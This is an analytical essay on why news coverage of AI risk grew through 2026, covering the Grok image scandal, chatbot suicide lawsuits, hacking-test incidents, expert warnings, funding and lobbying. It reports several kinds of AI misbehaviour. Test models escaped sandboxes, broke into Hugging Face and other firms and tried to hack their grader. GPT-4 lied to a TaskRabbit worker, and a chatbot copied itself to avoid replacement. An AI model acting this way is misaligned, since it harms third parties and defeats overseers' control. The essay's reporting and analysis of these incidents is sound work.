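The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that 23,000 of those showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The figure for children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could easily move that count up or down by 20, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, even if the researchers judged every image correctly. The New York Times (2026) more conservatively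 estimated that Grok generated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

Governments reacted within days. On 6 January, Chan (2026) described an international backlash in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later it welcomed X's announcement of new safeguards but kept the investigation open.

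The story lasted all year because every legal step gave journalists something new to report. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). By October Ofcom had begun to decide whether X had broken the law. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) also cites a Reuters finding that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. In November several plaintiffs alleged that Grok had made naked images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December, while the European Commission's investigation of X was still open.

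*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) attributes the scandal to xAI's decision to remove safeguards, or never build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok. Internal documents suggested that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If Vergnolle is right, reporters could investigate a company's decisions as well as a faulty product. Readers could also follow the story without knowing anything about machine learning.

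### Deaths and lawsuits

A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died that April sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, some from adults who said that ChatGPT had fed their delusions. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the app's technology, agreed to settle several families' cases.

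A lawsuit gives a journalist named people, a date and often pages of the chatbot's own messages, but it is not a finding that the chatbot caused the death. People in despair may be especially likely to confide in a chatbot, and some users will die by suicide whatever it writes. At the worldwide rate of roughly nine suicides a year per 100,000 people, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year.

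A handful of cases therefore can't show whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides. The messages are better evidence, because they can show that a chatbot discouraged a teenager from talking to his parents or repeatedly told him to get help. Editors had good reason to cover the lawsuits either way, because a company had sold a product to children and their parents were asking a court to decide whether it was safe.

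### Hacking tests that reached real companies

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack by people using its coding agent. In the cases that came to light in the summer of 2026, however, nobody had told the AI models to attack the organisations they broke into.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, reported the first case on 16 July. An AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company didn't know whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had done it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called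 this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed. More disclosures followed the report.

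| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had entered three organisations' systems |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic and OpenAI models that it was testing had acted against real people and organisations |
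| 6 August | Meta | One of its models had hacked another company |
| September | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January |
| 18 September | Google, after a *Wall Street Journal* report | Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May |

These disclosures all came within about nine weeks, and the coverage followed them, but the incidents went back to January. Without Hugging Face's report, Anthropic might not have looked for its own cases when it did. Google's case took the longest to become public after the testers knew about it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, says it notified the AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only after the newspaper had reported them.

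The failures were also less independent than the table suggests. Irregular ran the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents, and it attributed the Meta and Google cases to problems that had already appeared with other companies' models. In all of these tests, the models had internet access by mistake. The British institute gave its agents internet access on purpose, while OpenAI's models gained access on their own. The table therefore shows perhaps three kinds of failure, one of which happened at several companies.

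WDBO's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, an Associated Press story, describes the disclosures as cases of AI models "going rogue". The phrase is fair in that the models went beyond what their testers wanted. But the testers had told them to hack something, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. Google's model stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies.

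In July, Anthropic played down its models' part in the incidents, which it considered closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had been wrong about where they were. In September, after closer study, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real, and it called their behaviour misaligned. It also searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. One reason to take the revision seriously is that a company has little to gain from judging its own product more harshly.

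Before these incidents, the possibility that a model would break out of a test and attack a real company was largely hypothetical. The incidents also brought the term "AI safety" into what could have been an ordinary computer security story. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

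### Warnings from people with standing

Some of the most widely reported stories about AI risk involved no failure. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". More than 150 people signed at first, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, Musk, Google's research director Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. The letter was mild, focusing on how AI might benefit humanity and asking researchers to avoid "potential pitfalls". One of its promoters, the physicist Max Tegmark, hoped it would bring together people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press was exaggerating the danger.

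In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published another famous letter, much blunter than the last. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter raised the possibility of losing control of civilisation, as well as concerns about propaganda and job losses. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed it, including Bengio, Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

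On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had spent decades developing neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots, and had shared computing's highest award with Bengio and Yann LeCun. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on 30 May. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it.

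Editors could think these warnings worth printing without believing any of them. If an airline's chief engineer resigned to warn passengers about its aircraft, newspapers would report it before anyone had checked the aircraft. Hinton's warning carried particular weight because he had given up a job to make it and was casting doubt on his own life's work. The company heads are harder to judge because they kept building the systems they had warned about.

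The timing also partly fits. Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage used more language about danger and mentioned unspecified "AI risks" more often in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The pause letter and Hinton's departure both fell within those months, but a six-month average can't show whether the change began before or after the letter. Warnings also differ from the lawsuits and the hacking incidents because scientists can repeat them whenever they like, and another round came in September 2026.

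### Can incident records show that harm rose?

The evidence so far shows that journalists had real events to cover. The case would be stronger if AI's harms had measurably increased, and the analysis by Mylius and colleagues that Booth describes seems to offer a way to check. In it, reports of malicious use and of harmful interactions with chatbots rose, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell. If journalists had simply started paying more attention to everything about AI, reports of every kind of harm should have risen.

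But journalists' interests also change. If editors lost interest in biased algorithms and turned to deepfakes, the database would show the same pattern even if nothing had changed in the world. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found an earlier shift in coverage. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent in reports from 2015 to 2018, but by 2019 the focus had moved from robots to subjects such as predictive policing. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to companies and governments adopting more algorithms. That is plausible, but their data are news reports, which can't confirm it.

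The AI Incident Database is built from news reports, so using it to explain why the news grew is circular. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 AI scams in each of two years. If reporters cover 5% of them in the first year and 15% in the second, the database records 50 scams and then 150. It would record the same numbers if reporters covered 5% in both years and the scams tripled to 3,000. Chen and colleagues accept that nobody can work out the total number of incidents from the database. They also attribute a dip in 2022 to how its editors collected reports.

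The OECD's monitor has the same weakness. The OECD has called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". That is probably true, but a rise in reported incidents shows a rise in all incidents only if the share that gets reported stays the same. Heavy coverage can also inflate the count, because the software sometimes counts one event twice. For example, the OECD's entries *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), both dated 6 August, appear to cover the same event.

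Evidence gathered independently of news stories avoids this circularity. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled Grok's output, and Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins that two of the victims had missed. These sources show that the harm was real, and in both cases it had grown from close to nothing a few years earlier. In 2022 no chatbot was making millions of sexualised images of real people in under two weeks, and no language model could have carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

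Scams are harder to assess, because criminals were committing fraud long before they had AI, and victims often can't tell whether the scammer used it. Since 2023, more than a third of the incidents in the database have involved an AI system whose developer nobody has identified, so there is often no known company whose records could settle the question. Official reports will help only a little, because the EU's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities.

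Mylius is working on a framework that borrows from disease surveillance, which faces a similar problem. Recorded infections rise when doctors test more people, so epidemiologists also test random samples of the population at regular intervals. The equivalent for AI would be to ask a random sample of people the same questions every year about fraud, fake images and chatbots, and to follow up some of the answers. Such a survey could also pick up harms that seldom make news. Mylius points out that losses of privacy and rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to a great deal of harm, so the news may understate these harms even while it exaggerates the growth of others.

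## The view that companies and campaigners drive the coverage

Even a real event may need somebody to bring it to the public's attention. Suppose an AI company tests a new model, sees it deceive a tester and describes the episode in a document published on launch day. An analyst at a nonprofit, whose salary comes from a foundation worried about extinction, explains to a reporter why the episode is frightening. The same foundation pays for the reporter's fellowship. A Senate aide who once held a similar fellowship includes the article in a briefing for a hearing, and the hearing leads to more articles. All these people may be honest and good at their jobs, and they need not have conspired, since each has a reason to pass the story on. But without the company's publicity and the foundation's money, fewer readers would have heard about the test.

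Critics often make several claims at once. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, writes that doomsday talk exaggerates what software can do, prepares the way for protectionist laws and distracts people from other harms, and that lazy reporters go along with it. Other critics add that rich donors pay for the alarm. These claims need different evidence, and they can conflict, since a donor who pays campaigners to stop AI development isn't obviously helping a company sell AI.

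### Do warnings sell the product?

Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that AI companies need enormous investment and so have to present their product as the most powerful technology in history, which warnings that it could end civilisation help them do. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings at the time. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. The writer Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, lists talk of an apocalypse as one part of the hype around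 ChatGPT, along with the spectacle of competition between technology giants.

People raising money for AI do have an incentive to issue warnings, because they benefit if investors expect it to be powerful, but it is harder to show that the warnings bring in customers or money. Serazio also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, so when companies advertise to the public, they promote convenience. Investors might respond to fear more favourably than television viewers do, but at least one has complained about it. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that in August 2026 Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to new data centres.

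If the warnings are meant as advertising, they would normally count as a failure, because many people seem to believe them without wanting more of the product. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, cite a poll in which 60% of American voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers" and 60% wanted the country to slow AI development for safety's sake even if China got ahead.

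The warnings might still help companies by influencing regulators instead of customers. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives talk about future catastrophes, which can make discrimination and deepfakes look minor. Kayser-Bril notes that official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 did not mention societal collapse. By September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the statement on extinction published that May.

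This is good evidence that the warnings changed how politicians talked. It is weaker evidence that the warnings protected the companies, because EU lawmakers added duties for the most capable general-purpose models while negotiating the AI Act. Kayser-Bril suspects that executives noticed a useful story and kept telling it, and considers a secret agreement less likely. The comparison with other industries also supports both sides. The nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors, presumably because it thought fear was bad for business.

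Many people who warn about AI, including Hinton, Bengio and most of the researchers in the survey Alexander cites, have no AI product to sell. Companies can still profit from independent scientists' fears, but the marketing theory doesn't explain why those scientists are afraid.

### Do companies want rules that hurt their rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it, often to keep competitors out. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former "AI czar", accuses Anthropic of attempting this. As Kahn describes it, Sacks claims that the company uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly unless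 its revenue keeps accelerating. People on the left have a similar worry. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants the government to regulate AI but not to let Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

Capture could work through fixed compliance costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a new rule costs every developer $20 million a year. In August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, so it would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. But if the rule exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, only Anthropic would have to pay.

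Amodei says that Anthropic tries to design its proposals this way, to slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An exemption doesn't fully answer the objection, because a growing start-up would face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious rival. Sacks also fears that a licensing agency, a "DMV for AI" like the offices that license American drivers, would delay the approval of models while Chinese developers went ahead. Kahn replies that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of regulation, although the big chains probably find it easier to comply.

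The companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than their essays are. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress that a new agency should license the most powerful models. The next month *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a safety bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but the governor vetoed it.

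If strict safety rules protected the biggest companies, more of them should have supported that bill. Capture is therefore a reasonable suspicion about Anthropic but a poor explanation of the industry as a whole. It also conflicts with a concern Trump has raised, because the same rules can't both keep the leading companies on top and ruin them. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that Trump asked why the companies' leaders would want regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

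Capture would also explain lobbying better than it explains news coverage, unless the companies created the news. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that attracted enormous attention. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Messages or payments between Coxon and the company about the resignation would support this, but it would not be enough that the publicity suited Anthropic's policy goals.

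Sacks also proposed a test of the companies' sincerity. He argued that if they find their unreleased models frightening, they should slow down without waiting for regulation. If they don't slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The test is too harsh on a company with competitors, because if it slows down alone it may lose customers to companies that keep going, and the danger will remain. In July 2026 senior employees of several AI laboratories had signed a statement acknowledging the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The companies could avoid that problem by slowing down together, but this might be illegal.

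### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to Huamani, they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed. They also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

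Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because customers usually benefit when companies compete. If two airlines agreed not to introduce faster aircraft, passengers could complain that they were getting a worse service, even if both airlines gave safety as the reason. The subscribers similarly argue that their subscriptions will be worth less if the models improve more slowly. They object to a private agreement replacing competition, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

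The court may have to decide whether executives who publicly endorse an essay have made an agreement. In the essay, Amodei had raised the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work, a statement that may help the plaintiffs. Congress is unlikely to grant a waiver easily. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

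The lawsuit is hard to reconcile with the claim that the warnings are advertising. If the companies were only trying to impress investors, they would not intend to slow down, and the subscribers would lose nothing. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear of extinction and said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. The case also shows that a warning can expose a company to legal costs. Four of the largest AI developers became defendants in a proposed nationwide class action within a week of calling for caution.

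### Who pays for advocates, staff and reporters?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about what she calls the "AI panic", argues that wealthy donors built much of the movement behind it. The donations are well documented. Large donors include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. In 2021, Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

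Some of this money pays people who work in policy and journalism. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation has also supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in newsrooms such as *Time* and NBC News. Tarbell says its donors have no control over what the reporters write. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which published Hashim and colleagues' article on the polls.

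AI companies and their investors also fund fellowships and political groups. Two months after its first report, Politico found that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies had supported a different fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress. The industry's election spending has gone to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

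| Who paid | What for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, since January 2024 | Groups working on "navigating transformative AI" | More than $205 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others, 2025 | Leading the Future | About $125 million |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public First Action | $20 million |
| Meta, 2024 | Federal lobbying on all subjects | About $24 million |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Federal lobbying | About $1.8 million |
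| Anthropic, 2024 | Federal lobbying | About $0.7 million |

These amounts aren't directly comparable, because much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to technical research and Meta lobbies about many things besides AI. But they do show that both sides are paying for influence and that the companies are not united behind the warnings. Anthropic's $20 million is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025.

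The grants show that donors have made it easier to work on AI risk and write about it, but not that donors caused most of the coverage. If 50 reporters on fellowships each wrote three articles a week about AI, they would produce 150 articles. The OECD's monitor finds about 7,000 AI events in the news each week, many of them covered in several articles. A few reporters at influential outlets could still have a disproportionate effect, because other journalists follow those outlets. Researchers could compare the fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same desks to see whether the fellows write more about extinction and less about, say, discrimination.

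The timing also counts against money as the main cause. The field lost the FTX Future Fund's money in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and coverage surged anyway. Donors had funded some of the experts whom reporters then called, so the earlier grants probably influenced what the articles contained, but they don't explain why editors suddenly wanted so many articles.

### Do reporters check what companies tell them?

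In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign Pull the Plug, freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) complains that journalists repeat round-number estimates of the chance of extinction and seldom ask for evidence. Jones calls the companies' side of this "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power. The complaint about the numbers is fair, because a reporter who hears that the chance of extinction is 10% can at least ask how the speaker arrived at that figure and what would change it.

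Research on news sources gives the complaint some support. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, a summary of a 2018 study, reports that British journalists used nearly twice as many industry sources as academic ones and six times as many as government ones. It also reports that 12% of articles mentioned Elon Musk.

The academics that journalists quoted often had company ties too. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 Reuters Institute study, covered the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. It counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each one between 1980 and September 2019.

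| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned scholars' share of news mentions | 76.9% | 70% |
| The same ten scholars' share of academic citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Scholars with an industry affiliation | 20 of 150 | 29 of 150 |
| Their share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of academic citations | 15% | 19.3% |
| Scholars whom the outlets never mentioned | 61.7% | 56% |

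The best-known result is that ten scholars received at least 70% of the mentions in each country, but it applies only to this sample of prominent academics. Academics made up about 17% of sources in the 2018 study, so ten people with three-quarters of the academic mentions would account for only about an eighth of all sources. The link with industry is strong but hard to interpret. Companies have large press offices, and busy reporters return to people who answer quickly and speak well. But technology companies also hire famous researchers, so some scholars may have been famous before they had industry ties.

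The data also end more than three years before ChatGPT, and the researchers counted every mention of a scholar in AI news, whether or not the scholar was warning about anything. A newer study, *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), looked at coverage from mid-2023 to early 2024 and again found a strong industry presence. Product launches and uses of AI at work dominated the news, and social concerns got much less space.

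Uncritical reporting doesn't necessarily make coverage more frightening. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that the news presented AI positively and in economic terms. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, concluded that reporters often accept claims about what AI can do without checking them. For most of the past decade, these were mainly claims that AI would be useful. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which used a language model to classify articles as positive, negative or neutral about AI, reports a "cautionary bias" in North American news. If companies and their employees have started to talk more about danger, reporters with the same habits would repeat those warnings as readily as they repeated the earlier claims. Uncritical reporting amplifies whatever message powerful sources choose,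 but doesn't explain why they choose it.

A story about GPT-4 shows how details can be lost in retelling. In 2023 OpenAI reported that the model had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to block bots. The model had told the worker it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari later told the story on television as evidence that AI could manipulate people.

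Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares this version with the records of the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. Researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a TaskRabbit account and a false name, and passed its messages to the worker. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that the worker could solve the puzzle. OpenAI's published account left out these details, which made the model look much more independent than it was. But nobody seems to have told the model to invent the vision impairment, so the deception still deserved reporting. Quanta Magazine also corrected its own first description of how the researchers had intervened.

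Hinton told a similar story in London in July 2025, about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. Quanta Magazine traces it to an experiment by Apollo Research, in which the researchers told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. Leaving out that instruction turns a story about a machine following an extreme order into one about a machine that wants to live. Following such orders is less strange but could still be dangerous, since users also give careless instructions.

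The hacking incidents of summer 2026 are harder to dismiss as company publicity, because a victim disclosed the first one and a newspaper reported Google's before Google did. But reporters had to rely on Anthropic's account for other details, including how many test runs the company searched and what it found in them.

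## What the coverage of September 2026 shows

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic quit within days of one another in February 2026 and publicly warned about the risks of AI. Their departures made national news, but no coverage like September's followed. On 8 September another researcher left Anthropic with a warning, and six days later the dangers of AI led the evening news on American television.

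The two episodes can help test the rival explanations for the growth in coverage. If journalists report on AI risk because AI fails, something should have happened between February and September to make such a warning more newsworthy. If companies and campaigners drive the coverage, the second warning should have received more of it because of who promoted it and what they stood to gain.

### From a resignation to the evening news

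Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also said that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, so that figure probably counts many people more than once. Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. The next day Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

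Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Saturday, 12 September, and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He was struck that the agents worked as a group, with some sacrificing themselves for the others, and that they tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

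He had thought that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress
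- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its competitors did. The other two depended on other companies and governments.

Musk replied, "Dario is right," and Altman agreed. Hashim and colleagues quote Altman's later clarification that "pacing" meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, not stopping. By Sunday, the heads of three rival companies had endorsed some kind of slowdown.

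President Trump rejected the idea the same day. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, and on Monday 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), another Associated Press story. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

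Other politicians' responses didn't divide neatly by party. Barack Obama wrote that AI's potential impact was "not overhyped" and that voluntary standards from a few companies wouldn't be enough. Vance said anyone creating "Frankenstein" should stop instead of asking the government for regulation, which at least allowed that the companies might be building something dangerous. Sacks told the companies they didn't need permission to slow down. Two Republicans in close Senate races also departed from Trump's message. Susan Collins wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks, and Mike Rogers said, "we must slow down development of AI".

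### How the networks, Fox and newspapers treated it

The season premiere of *60 Minutes* on CBS on 13 September, the evening before Trump's posts, closed with a short commentary on the warnings about AI by Ross Douthat, a new correspondent, who said that "no story looms larger". Gilmour (2026), in *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut*, quotes Douthat's evidence that an AI system had taken 88 hours to solve a mathematical problem that people had struggled with for almost a century, that other AI systems had hacked into companies, and that a researcher had quit with a warning about extinction. Douthat told viewers that they didn't have to believe "that prophecy", but that there might be only a "narrow window" to make AI safe.

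NBC's *Today* opened the next morning with "Doomsday warning!" The presenter, Savannah Guthrie, interviewed Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic*, who was "extremely worried" and described the attack on Hugging Face. On ABC's *World News Tonight*, David Muir began with Trump's rejection of the "new and dire warnings about AI" and added that three leading rivals in the industry now wanted to slow down. Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) quotes both programmes and dates Muir's introduction to 15 September.

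ABC and NBC had also led their newscasts on the evening of 14 September with what Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, calls "hysterical fears". Bonilla, who writes for NewsBusters, a site run by a conservative media-monitoring group, thought that CBS's evening news let viewers decide for themselves. Programmes on a single network can differ as much as the networks do. Within about a day, CBS broadcast both Douthat's warning and a newscast that a critic of the other networks' coverage found fair. Two weeks later, its *Sunday Morning* programme asked experts whether to take the warnings seriously, in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026).

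Opinions on Fox News varied, but its best-known hosts were mostly suspicious of the people giving the warnings. Decoding Fox News (2026), a newsletter critical of the channel, summarises 20 hours of its programmes from the week ending 20 September. Jesse Watters called Coxon a "suspicious whistleblower", pointed out that a huge stock-market listing was approaching, and linked the AI companies to Obama and the Democrats. The newsletter found no formal tie between Coxon and Obama. Watters also said that AI might need a little regulation in ten or twenty years. Greg Gutfeld compared AI to a kitchen blender. In *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post*, on Fox's website, the media columnist Kurtz (2026) linked the flood of coverage to Coxon's post and raised the possibility of hype.

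The Associated Press, whose stories run in many newspapers, was calmer. Its report on Coxon let readers judge the motives on both sides by mentioning that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make products seem all-powerful, that Coxon denied a "marketing stunt", and that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune's headline for the same report was less careful, giving Coxon "3 years of working at the lab", though the article says that he divided those years between Anthropic and OpenAI. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, says that he spent four months at Anthropic. That is long enough to hear what colleagues fear, but the headline implied that he had worked there much longer.

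In the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) found that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". That seems true of the broadcasts quoted here, which reported who was worried and who wasn't but included little about how an AI might escape control.

These comparisons rest partly on quotations that critics picked because the quotations annoyed them. A conservative columnist looking for panic on NBC will quote "Doomsday warning!" and skip the careful parts, and a newsletter writer who dislikes Fox will mention the blender. To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to code full transcripts without knowing which network each came from.

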